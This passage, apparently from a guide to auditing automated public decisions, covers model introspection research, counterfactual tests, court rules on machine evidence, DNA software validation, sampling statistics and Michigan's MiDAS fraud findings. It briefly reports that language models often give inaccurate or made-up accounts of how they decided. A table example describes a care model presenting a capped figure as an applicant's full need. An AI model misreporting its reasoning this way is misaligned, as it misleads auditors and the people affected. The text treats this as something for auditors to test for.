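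Other experiments give more support to the idea that models can know how they decide. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision. The models could then report those weights accurately, although nothing in the question revealed them. An auditor would want similar information about a care award. However, the models may have learned during training how they generally decide, rather than observing a particular decision as it happens.

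Researchers have also changed a model's *activations*, the internal numbers it calculates while processing text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models, which sometimes detected the change. Lindsey acknowledges that models' reports about themselves are often inaccurate and that some apparent introspection is made up.

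Singh and colleagues suspected that models in such experiments notice only that something is unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody changed its activations. Four open models still often reported interference with their activations, even after the researchers told them to distinguish the two situations. The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so their result does not directly refute his. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) later changed activations while keeping the visible text the same, and found evidence that the internal change caused the model's report. There is therefore fairly good evidence that models can sometimes detect an artificial disturbance, but nobody has shown that a model can reliably list the ordinary influences on a decision such as Mrs Lind's award.

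An auditor with white-box access could examine the model's activations instead of relying on its explanation. A *probe*, a simple program, can learn to read a property such as an applicant's sex from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information was present inside the model, but not that the model used it. To test whether it did, the auditor has to alter the corresponding pattern in the activations and see whether the award changes. Arcuschin and colleagues cite research by Karvonen and Marks in which internal representations of demographic characteristics caused biased decisions.

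This test could help with proxies such as Mrs Lind's choir. Removing every clue to her sex could make the file unrealistic, but altering the model's internal pattern for sex might deal with all the clues at once. The same pattern may carry legitimate information, however, such as the effects of a condition that is more common in women, so the auditor would need to interpret a changed award carefully. The auditor would also need the exact model version and would normally have to recreate the activations, because few agencies would have stored them. If the auditor can edit the file cleanly, they can answer the same question with a counterfactual test, which requires less access and fewer assumptions.

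### Using a stated reason in an audit

The auditor should set the acceptable range before reading the model's reasons, because a fluent argument for granting 22 hours could influence what the auditor considers reasonable. The auditor can then treat each reason as a claim to check. Suppose the model's explanation gives family support as the reason for reducing the hours, and the policy forbids this deduction. The auditor removes the sentence about weekend cooking from the daughter's note and runs the case 20 times. As a control, the auditor instead removes an equally long sentence about Mrs Lind's garden.

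Suppose 5 of the 20 awards are under 24 hours with the cooking edited out, compared with 12 of 20 with the garden edited out. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 64, so the cooking probably lowers the model's awards. If both edits left 12 low awards, the test would not support the stated reason, and the auditor should look for another cause. In either case, the auditor would base the finding on the test and the policy, not on the model's description of itself.

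| What the model's reasons contain | What the auditor should check | What the reasons cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| "No record of a fall" | Whether the discharge note was among the inputs, and whether adding it changes the award | That the missing note caused the low award |
| "Family support" | Whether the policy allows the deduction, and whether removing the cooking changes the award | That the model made the deduction |
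| No mention of sex | Whether changing her sex in the file changes the award | That her sex had no influence |
| A statement that women need less help with housework | Whether the agency adopted the statement, and whether changing her sex changes the award | That her sex lowered this award |

The auditor should give more weight to reasoning that the agency logged before the award than to an answer the model gave after the complaint. If neither can be tested because the supplier has withdrawn the model, the auditor should record the stated reason as unconfirmed. The auditor should judge the award by whether it lies within the acceptable range, not by how convincing the explanation is.

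An agency can, however, adopt a model's stated reason as its own. If the caseworker read the statement about women and housework and approved the award because of it, the agency relied on a forbidden factor, however the model produced the statement. The auditor would then be judging the caseworker's reason, and would need evidence that the caseworker had adopted it, such as a note in the file or the wording of the award letter.

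## How do courts treat machine evidence that cannot be cross-examined?

If Mrs Lind took her case to court, her lawyer could question the assessor who visited her, which is called *cross-examination* when the witness is from the other side. The lawyer could ask how long the visit lasted, whether Mrs Lind got out of her chair without help, and why the form described her as steady when her doctor's letter mentions poor balance. The language model that proposed 22 hours would also produce answers to a lawyer's questions, but its account of its own decision is weak evidence. American courts faced a simpler version of this problem by the 1940s, when prosecutors offered readings from a breath tester called the Drunk-O-Meter. Lawyers have since proposed several substitutes for cross-examination, and an auditor can use most of them.

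### What cross-examination is meant to expose

A human witness may lie, speak unclearly, misremember or have misperceived what happened. Courts generally exclude *hearsay*, a statement somebody made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. One reason is that nobody can cross-examine an absent speaker.

Roth argues in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that machines have weaknesses comparable to those of human witnesses. Jurors can inspect a bloodstained knife themselves once a witness confirms where it came from, but a machine's report that a driver was drunk helps them only if the machine is credible. According to Roth, such a report can be false by design, unclear or based on faulty analysis.

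| Weakness in a person | Example: the assessor | Roth's machine counterpart | Example: the care model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | She claims to have watched Mrs Lind climb the stairs but did not | Falsehood by design | Its instructions cap proposals at 25 hours, so it describes 25 as the full need of someone who needs 30 |
| Ambiguity | "Manages meals" could mean alone or with help | Inarticulateness | "22 hours" may or may not include the daughter's cooking |
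| Misperception | She takes one good day for Mrs Lind's usual condition | Analytical error | It counts six days of washing instead of seven |
| Faulty memory | She fills in the form a week late | None | None |

A machine can produce a falsehood by design without anybody intending to deceive, if a programmer makes a mistake or the machine learns a false pattern in training. The other two faults can come from errors in programming, input or operation, or from worn parts or the machine's surroundings. Roth says machines do not suffer memory loss.

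Other parts of cross-examination have no equivalent for machines. A witness takes an oath and risks punishment for lying, and jurors can watch her hesitate. The threat of punishment can influence the people who build and run a model, but not the model itself.

Courts have often treated a machine's output as an object instead of a statement. In 2003 American officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border, but he said he had been on the Mexican side. An officer had entered GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labelled marker north of the border. The appeal court agreed that the marker would have been classic hearsay if a person had placed it by hand, but held that the hearsay rule did not apply because software had placed it. The court considered that doubts about reliability could be dealt with under the rules on authentication, which require a party to show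 that an item is what the party claims.

Authentication shows where a result came from, but a genuine result can still be wrong. Likewise, an auditor who confirmed that the declared model produced the figure of 22 hours would still not know whether that figure was acceptable.

### Substitutes for cross-examination

Roth proposes safeguards that would give jurors enough information to judge risky machine evidence, instead of having courts exclude all of it. Each safeguard suggests a step for an auditor.

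Her *design protocols* apply before anyone uses the machine. They include software testing and "adversarial design", in which people with competing interests help choose the variables and assumptions. An auditor comes in too late to take part, but can list the assumptions that affected the disputed award and ask who had a chance to object to them. If the model's instructions assume that relatives will keep helping, the auditor should ask whether anyone who represents applicants saw that assumption.

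*Pretrial access* would let the opposing party run the machine with other inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical cases to an expert. The auditor does the same with the reruns and counterfactual tests of Mrs Lind's file. Roth would also give the opposing party the machine's earlier outputs, because American prosecutors must already hand over certain earlier statements by their witnesses. The auditor can likewise ask for the model's proposals for other people who had recently fallen. If it usually added five hours for a fall but none for Mrs Lind, the agency should explain the difference.

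Judges also apply reliability tests to expert evidence. Roth complains that they usually admit a machine's conclusions if studies show a low error rate and the underlying method is sound. She wants them to check the software too, because a programmer can implement a sound method badly. The auditor checks the rule and the arithmetic separately for the same reason.

To *impeach* a witness is to give the court reasons to doubt her. Roth would let a party impeach a machine by showing that it contradicted itself, that it could not do the task, or that the people behind it were biased. An auditor can look for the same things. If the supplier's fee rises when the agency's spending on care falls, the auditor has a good reason not to rely on the supplier's own tests, though this would not prove that 22 hours is too low.

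Some American states do not allow a conviction on an accomplice's word alone. Roth suggests a similar *corroboration* rule for risky machines and for results within a certain margin of error. In an audit, the independent assessors' figures can corroborate the award, which matters most when the award is near the edge of the acceptable range.

Roth goes further in criminal cases, where the US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. She thinks that some software, especially secret software built for use in court, should count as a witness. Since nobody can confront software face to face, she interprets the right as a right to challenge its credibility effectively.

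### DNA software as a test case

*Probabilistic genotyping* software analyses samples that may contain DNA from several people. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, describe how American laboratories use it. An analyst enters data from a crime-scene sample and from a suspect, along with an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software then calculates a *likelihood ratio*:

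LR = P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)

E is the DNA evidence. H1 might be that the suspect and two unknown people contributed, and H2 that three unknown people did. A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times as probable under H1 as under H2. The odds that the suspect contributed also depend on the other evidence, so they need not be 1,000 to 1.

Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that a suspect contributed to a sample at 1 to 1,000. A likelihood ratio of one million raises them to 1,000 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. If the correct ratio was 1,000, the odds are only even, a probability of 50%. Both ratios are evidence that the suspect contributed, so a test that checks only whether the software links the right people to a sample would miss the error. Roth likewise warns that software that rarely links an innocent person to a sample may still produce ratios that are wrong by orders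 of magnitude.

A laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases. These tests should establish an *operational range*, the kinds of sample on which the laboratory has shown that the software performs acceptably. The number of contributors, the total amount of DNA and each person's share of it all matter. In *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, American federal courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the laboratories' ranges. In *Lewis*, the court admitted some results and excluded others after a similar analysis.

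An auditor can follow these courts by comparing the disputed case with the cases the agency used to test the care model. If none of those cases involved a person who had recently fallen, the agency cannot use its test results to defend the 22 hours.

### When an audit meets the standard but proves little

A published standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for these laboratory tests, and a court may count compliance in favour of admitting the evidence, as one did in *Anderson*. Jin and colleagues compared the standard with five laboratory reports from 2016 to 2024 on STRmix, a widely used program. They concluded that all five reports could be read as compliant despite falling short of the standard's aims.

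The main weakness was the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors, which strongly affects the result. In a New York report, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Some of the resulting ratios wrongly suggested that actual contributors had not contributed. The laboratory said that a trained analyst would notice such a result and correct it, but never tested whether analysts did. The tests reported from Palm Beach and Maryland avoided the problem by using the true number, which an analyst in a real case does not know.

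The choice of samples was another weakness. Relatives share much of their DNA, so mixtures from relatives are more likely to implicate an innocent person. Colorado and Maryland tested such mixtures, but the other three reports described only samples with varying amounts of shared DNA. None of the five reports stated the full range of samples the laboratory planned to analyse, so a reader could not tell whether the tests covered it. The reports also did not set limits on the software's use based on the errors found in testing. Without such limits, a judge cannot do what the courts did in *Ortiz* and *Johnston*.

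Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the wording of the standard, which requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters without always specifying the required tests. It also covers the software's performance and the analyst's input separately, so a laboratory can comply without testing them together.

The study shows how little a laboratory can do and still meet the standard, but not how often laboratories do so little. The researchers chose the most permissive reading wherever the wording was unclear, and an official inspector might be stricter. Three of the five reports were older than the standard, and only Maryland's included a claim of compliance with it. STRmix's developers say that 91 American laboratories use it, so these five reports may not be typical. Two of the five researchers often testify as experts in cases involving such software. The study does not show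 that STRmix gave a wrong result in any criminal case.

The New York figures are the most useful part for an auditor because they show that software that works well with perfect entries can do worse with the entries people actually make. If Mrs Lind's agency tested its model on forms that experts had completed carefully, the results may not apply to a form that an assessor filled in after a short visit.

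### Testing conditions close to the case

Roth points out that developers often test software under ideal conditions, while laboratories rely on it most for difficult samples. A better test would resemble the disputed case, and the opposing party would have access, as Roth proposes. For a DNA sample, a laboratory could mix small amounts of DNA from five known people, two of them brothers. An expert for the defence would choose some of the mixtures, and the laboratory's own analysts would estimate the number of contributors without knowing the answer.

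In Mrs Lind's case, someone who represents applicants could write 20 files about people in their eighties who live alone, have poor balance and have recently fallen at night. Some files might mention the fall only on the last page of a hospital letter. Independent assessors would set an acceptable range for each file before the model ran. If the model's proposal fell below the range in 12 of the 20, the agency could no longer cite good average results to support her award.

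That result would not mean the model fails 60% of such applicants, because an opponent chooses difficult cases. The auditor should report it separately from any error rate based on randomly chosen files.

### Proposed Rule 707

In US federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to help the court, rest on sufficient facts, and apply reliable methods reliably to the case. If an expert uses AI, the judge can examine the AI under this rule. But Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the rule does not clearly apply when the witness merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works.

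The committee proposed Rule 707 in 2025 to close this gap. Under the text reprinted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the conditions of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a witness would have to meet them. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments. The committee voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Justice Department opposed, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

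Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice feared that routine location data and security footage would have to meet the higher standard. Others objected that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts they might need. One witness told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that no rule was needed yet, because parties were unlikely to offer such evidence without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already doing so, especially in criminal cases.

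Some critics also worried that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She suggested that the rule instead cover "computer-generated conclusions", which would exclude ordinary footage.

In May 2026 the committee decided to study a new draft instead of advancing the rule. The draft refers to artificial intelligence instead of machine-generated evidence and would require the party offering the evidence to give notice. That party would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

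Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether the training data represent the people concerned, and whether independent evaluators have had access. Judges should also consider what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce its output. An auditor could ask Mrs Lind's agency all these questions, although the rule would govern trials, not care awards.

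The note says that judges should usually find a method unreliable if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. But it allows an expert to overcome this by explaining how the system was trained and showing that its error rate is low. An overall error rate is little help in judging an unusual case.

The committee returned to the subject in Boston on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reported that experts on a panel about Rule 707 struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The law firm's account mentions no vote. The new draft illustrates the difficulty. It defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set, and Australia's rules-based funding algorithm arguably fits that definition.

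In November, Overley reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. Before the Boston meeting, Bloomberg Law had already estimated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that no version of Rule 707 could take effect for more than three years.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant committed the crime. No American evidence rule directly prevents this. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing framework to decide which ones courts should admit.

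Furman's report says the hearsay rule probably does not help, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Roth made a similar objection in 2017 and added that the rule already excludes too much relevant evidence. Bellin's proposal would stop a police officer from just repeating ChatGPT's conclusion, but a judge deciding whether to admit that conclusion would still need some way to test it. An auditor can accept Bellin's basic point without settling this dispute. A caseworker who says "the system assessed her at 22 hours" is repeating a claim that still needs support.

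### Who can be questioned instead?

Some defendants have argued that a machine's output is really a statement by the person who programmed or operated it, so that person must testify. Roth rejects this argument. In a case about drugs in a blood sample, a federal appeals court noted that the technicians could not say independently whether the blood contained drugs and could only refer to the machine's data. Roth compares a programmer to an expert's doctoral supervisor, who influenced the expert's opinion but did not examine the patient.

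Jurors may still need a programmer's evidence to judge the machine. Roth also suggests requiring designers, operators or the people who enter data to testify when a court cannot otherwise check the inputs. Before choosing questions, an auditor should work out what each person could know.

The *developer* can explain what data the model learned from, which tests it failed and which faults the company knew about on 16 March. The developer may also know that the model tends to ignore the last pages of long files. But the developer never met Mrs Lind and probably never saw her file. Programmers often cannot predict what a complex program will do, so asking the developer "Why 22 hours?" is likely to produce a guess. It is more useful to ask "Which kinds of applicant did you leave out of your tests?" The auditor should also ask for the test results, because the developer has a stake in the answer.

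The *operator*, the person who prepared the file and started the model, can say which documents went in, which settings applied and whether there were earlier runs. The auditor can compare these answers with the log. An operator who only ran the model cannot say whether it was reliable or how much weight it gave to a document.

The assessor supplied part of the input and is the only one of these people who saw Mrs Lind at home. She can explain what she meant by "manages meals" and say whether Mrs Lind seemed unusually well that day. She visited before the fall, so she could not have learned about it from the visit.

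The *official who adopted the output*, here the caseworker, cannot explain how the model arrived at 22 hours, but can say what they read, which policy they applied and why they accepted the figure. These are facts about the caseworker's own conduct, so ordinary questioning works well. The auditor should ask what the caseworker remembers about Mrs Lind before showing them her file or her complaint. Otherwise the caseworker may learn about the fall from the auditor and sincerely believe that they considered it in March. The auditor can then ask what would have made them reject 22 hours, and whether they had ever changed one of the model's proposals.

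Roth warns that human experts sometimes act as "mere scriveners" who read out a machine's conclusion, so the court seems to have examined the evidence when it has examined only the person reporting it. The same can happen in an audit. If the caseworker can only repeat the model's paragraph about "moderate needs" and "family support", the interview provides no evidence of human judgement.

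## How many decisions must be checked, and what can a pattern reveal?

Mrs Lind's file, the reruns of her case and the interview with her caseworker all concern one award. If the auditor also checks other people's awards, they can estimate how often the agency gets one wrong, and may find a fault that no single file would reveal.

### Drawing a random sample

A *random sample* is a set of cases picked by chance. Suppose the auditor gets a numbered list of the 10,000 applications that Mrs Lind's agency decided in a year. A computer picks numbers at random, and the auditor runs the same checks on each chosen case as on Mrs Lind's. The agency should have no say in which cases are picked.

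The auditor also has to check that the list is complete, since nobody can draw a case that is missing from it. The number of cases on the list should match a separate count of the applications received. If the agency cannot find the file for a chosen case, the auditor should report that the case could not be checked rather than simply draw another, because the decisions in lost files may be worse than the rest.

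### What a clean sample supports

Suppose a share p of all decisions is unacceptable. Each randomly chosen decision then has a 1 − p chance of being acceptable, and the chance that n of them are all acceptable is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true error rate is 5%, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 59 decisions is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. The chance is even smaller if the error rate is higher. An auditor who finds no errors in 59 decisions can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. A sample of 58 is just too small, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1%.

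To find the sample needed for another rate, the auditor sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1%, this gives 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 clean cases. Statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which puts n at roughly 3/p. It works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. The shortcut gives 60 cases for 5% and 300 for 1%. The number of cases needed is almost the same whether the agency makes 10,000 decisions a year or a million.

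A single error weakens the result. One unacceptable decision in a sample of 59 supports only the claim that fewer than 7.8% of decisions are unacceptable. With one error, the auditor would need a sample of 93 to support a figure below 5%. The auditor should fix the sample size beforehand, because someone who keeps drawing cases until the result looks good will eventually pass a bad system.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they miss half, finding no errors in 59 cases supports only the conclusion that the error rate is below 10%. At four hours a case, 59 reviews take 236 hours and 299 take 1,196, so an agency may be tempted to rush the reviews.

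Neither sample shows whether a decision the auditor did not draw was acceptable. A rate below 5% allows up to 499 unacceptable awards among the 10,000, and a rate below 1% allows up to 99. Mrs Lind's award could be one of them. The 95% confidence level describes how reliable the sampling method is, not the chance that her award was acceptable. She is also not a typical applicant, because she complained and had a fall after the home visit and before the decision.

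### Rare and high-stakes cases

In the earlier example, decisions about the 300 applicants with a rare condition had an error rate of 20%, but a random sample of 300 from all 10,000 applicants would include only about nine people from that group. All nine decisions would be acceptable about 13% of the time (0.8⁹), and that result would support only the conclusion that the group's error rate was below 28%.

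The auditor can *oversample* the group, which means drawing more of its cases than its size would justify. Suppose the auditor draws 60 cases from people with the rare condition and 240 from everyone else, and finds 12 unacceptable decisions among the 60 and one among the 240. Dividing 13 by 300 gives 4.3%, but this overstates the agency's overall error rate, because the group makes up 20% of the sample and only 3% of applicants. The auditor has to weight each rate by the group's real size:

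0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 0.42% ≈ 1.0%

Oversampling also makes sense where a mistake does great harm, such as a refusal of all care or an accusation of fraud. An overall rate can conceal such a category. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the American health-policy research organisation KFF, describes two reports by a federal inspector general on private insurers that provide Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people. The insurers refused certain kinds of care after a hospital stay at substantially higher rates than they refused requests in general. A high refusal rate is a good reason to draw extra cases from that category, though it does not prove that the refusals were wrong.

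### A lean inside the acceptable range

Suppose the policy allows the deduction for the daughter's cooking, so Mrs Lind's acceptable range is 21 to 25 hours and the assessors' median is 23. Her award of 22 is acceptable. The auditor draws 20 other awards at random and asks independent assessors about each. All 20 are within their acceptable ranges, but 18 are below the assessors' median.

If the system had no lean, each award would be as likely to fall above the median as below it, leaving aside any that equal it exactly. Twenty awards can fall above or below in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely ways. In 190 of these, exactly 18 awards are low. In another 20, 19 are low, and in one, all 20 are. The chance of a result at least this low is therefore

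(190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0002

or about 2 in 10,000. If the auditor would have been equally suspicious of 18 high awards, the chance is 4 in 10,000. Either way, luck is a poor explanation.

This result depends on how the auditor chose the awards and the assessors. If the 20 awards came from people who had complained, most would probably be low even in a fair system. If the same five assessors reviewed all 20 cases, the awards might look low only because those assessors are more generous than their colleagues. The auditor should draw different assessors for different cases where possible.

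ISA 540 likewise requires auditors of company accounts to consider whether judgements that are each reasonable indicate bias when taken together. A company that picks the most favourable figure in the range for every estimate can mislead investors even though each figure is acceptable on its own.

If a home care policy supports either 22 or 23 hours a week, an auditor has reason to allow an award of 22, but the policy doesn't justify choosing 22 nine times out of ten. If the agency's awards average one hour a week below the median, its 10,000 applicants together receive 520,000 fewer hours of care a year. The law may let an agency adopt a frugal policy, but someone with authority should do so openly, and applicants should be able to object. The agency should not acquire such a policy by accident when it buys a model.

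The auditor should therefore report that the system's awards tend to be low, even though each is acceptable on its own. This pattern does not prove that Mrs Lind should have received 23 hours, because an unbiased system would also give some people 22. But it gives the auditor less reason to trust the model's judgement about her supervision time, so the auditor should want better evidence that the caseworker considered it.

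### A lean against one group

A lean against one group is harder to see, because a lean in favour of another can cancel it out. Suppose the auditor draws awards for 40 women and 40 men, and all 80 are inside their ranges. Of the 80, 40 are below the assessors' median, so the sample shows no overall lean. But 30 of the women's awards are below the median, compared with 10 of the men's, a difference of 50 percentage points (95% interval about 31 to 69).

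The auditor should compare each award with the median for that person's own file, rather than compare women's average hours with men's. Women who apply may be older or more likely to live alone than men who apply. They would then need more help on average, so equal averages could hide a bias against them.

The pattern still doesn't show what caused the difference. The model may respond to an applicant's sex, or the assessors who visit people at home may describe men's difficulties in more detail. A counterfactual test, in which the auditor changes the sex in the files and runs the model again, can help to separate these explanations. If the results stay the same, the auditor should look at how the agency collects its information. The comparison with the independent assessors would also miss any bias they share with the model, since their median would be too low for women as well.

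### How Michigan's software found fraud

In these examples the auditor infers a fault from a pattern of results. In Michigan, much of the fault was in written rules that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency applied to tens of thousands of cases. The agency used software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. MiDAS went live in October 2013, and the agency stopped making automated fraud decisions in August 2015.

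Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment that the claimant caused by an intentional and material false statement or omission. In December 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* described how the agency reached its findings. MiDAS compared employers' quarterly wage reports with the weeks in which people had claimed benefits. If an employer did not give weekly figures, the software spread the wages evenly over the 13 weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did over longer periods. This could make someone appear to have worked while claiming benefits.

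MiDAS sent a questionnaire to anyone it flagged, asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefit. People had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. The software had no way to determine intent. If someone did not reply, it recorded intentional fraud by default. It did the same if they chose certain answers from a list, such as "I needed the money", even if they had also denied intentionally giving false information.

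Many people probably never saw the questions. MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, so it wrote to people who had stopped claiming and might have moved. Emails told them only to check their online accounts and did not mention fraud. The agency kept sending letters to the same addresses even after earlier letters had been returned.

The notices sent to one claimant, Khadija Cole, illustrate the agency's calculation. They stated that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014, and that the agency had overpaid her by $362 each week. The overpayments for those 13 weeks came to $4,706, and a penalty of four times that amount added $18,824. Identical earnings in 13 consecutive weeks should have made an auditor suspect that the figure was an average. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case does not show that she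 was innocent.

Sometimes staff, rather than the software, made the finding, but they used the same decision rules. CSG, the agency's contracted project manager, had recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant" to find fraud. The system was therefore meant to produce more fraud findings than staff had been willing to make.

According to the same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the agency's director switched off the automated decisions after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. Reviewers would have discovered this much earlier if they had taken a random sample of the findings and compared each one with the statute.

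### The re-review

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a lawsuit in February 2017 by agreeing to review its fraud findings, which it had already begun to do. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed.

| How the agency originally decided | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Reversals (approximate) |
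|---|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The reversals and the combined rate in the last row are calculated from the agency's percentages. At a 70% reversal rate, an auditor who drew five of these findings at random would have had a 99.8% chance of including at least one that the agency later reversed.

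FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that the agency had overturned 93% of the first 22,427 cases it reviewed. People suing the state later called this the system's error rate, but the first cases an agency finishes are not a random sample. If all of those cases are among the 40,195 in the final count, the agency reversed only about 75% of the others.

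The final 85% also does not measure how many people were innocent. The district court found that the reviewers had overturned every finding based on a failure to reply. A failure to reply was not evidence of intent, so the reviewers did not need to establish whether the person had committed fraud. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. But when someone had never replied, the agency could know only that it had no proof of intent.

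An auditor should still count all these findings as unacceptable. The criterion required evidence of intent, and the agency had none, so even a default finding against a guilty person failed it. Some people had done nothing wrong. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court recounts that the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman and took his tax refund after he protested. The agency later accepted that he had been eligible for his benefits and had concealed nothing.

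By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases in which staff had been involved and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. In 15%, it obtained new information from the claimant, and in 7.5%, it used information that had arrived after the original decision. The agency could stop averaging wages for all claimants, but new information from a claimant affects only that claimant's case.

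The official counts do not agree. The agency told the court that only about 14.8% of the findings might have resulted from what the claimants called "auto-adjudication", but its release attributed 40,195 of the unappealed cases, or 64%, to a computer program. The two figures evidently use different definitions of an automated decision. The court also referred to 67,740 affected individuals, while the agency counted 49,910 people. The agency's 62,784 unappealed cases and 4,955 cases resolved on appeal add up to 67,739, so the court's figure is probably a count of cases. An auditor who reports an error rate should state exactly what each unit is, such as a case or a person.

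### How the litigation ended

The 2017 settlement led to the re-review but did not provide damages. According to the district court's earlier ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, the state also agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and passed a law prohibiting fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified.

Five claimants, including Cole, had sued agency staff and contractors for damages in federal court, seeking to represent everyone whose fraud finding had involved MiDAS. In 2020 the judge found strong evidence that the system's procedures failed basic requirements of fairness, but refused to let the case proceed for the whole group because being subject to the same system did not show that each person had suffered the same wrong. Some people had received confusing notices, others had received none, and the averaging of wages had affected only some of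 them.

The judge thought a joint case might have suited one group, the people found guilty solely because they had not returned the questionnaire, though none of the claimants before him could properly represent that group. An auditor can likewise assess such a group together. If a rule has no lawful basis, every decision it alone determined is unacceptable. The auditor doesn't need to sample those decisions, only to confirm that the rule alone determined the one in dispute.

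In June 2023, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ended the case against the two remaining agency supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* It held that the supervisors had not violated clearly established law, because the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

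Bauserman's case, in the state courts, did lead to payments. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited it to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. In July 2022 the court held that claimants could seek damages for breaches of the state constitution. The Michigan Department of Attorney General announced a $20 million settlement in *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022), and reported in *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) that a judge had given final approval on 29 January 2024. The claimants' law firm, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, said in *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* that more than 3,000 people would share the settlement. That is far fewer than the number whose findings the agency reversed, mainly because of the cut-off date and because many people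 had never paid anything.

### Why overturn rates on appeal are not error rates

Only about 7% of Michigan's fraud findings were resolved through appeals. The agency later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed, so the absence of an appeal was poor evidence that a finding was sound. Many people had learned of the accusation only after the deadline for appealing.

People who appeal know about the decision, think they can win, and have the time or help to try, so they are not a random sample. A high overturn rate may therefore mean that people appeal only when they have a strong case. Appeals can also succeed because of new evidence, in which case the original decision may have been reasonable given the information available. Michigan's agency said that hearings often brought out facts it had not had before.

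In the United States, Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of Medicare, often require *prior authorization*, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment beforehand. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that insurers denied 7.7% of requests, or 4.1 million. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. The figures do not separate decisions by software from decisions by staff.

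The 80.7% overturn rate covers only the 11.5% of denials that were appealed, so it does not show that 80.7% of all denials were mistakes. Successful appeals amount to 0.115 × 0.807, or 9.3%, of all denials. Nobody knows how many of the other 88.5% would have been overturned on appeal. From the appeal figures alone, the overall rate could be anywhere from 9.3%, if none would have been, to 97.8%, if all would have been.

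A random sample of the 3.6 million unappealed denials would narrow this down. Suppose reviewers checked 300 and would have overturned 45, or 15%. The estimate for all denials would then be

0.115 × 80.7% + 0.885 × 15% ≈ 23%

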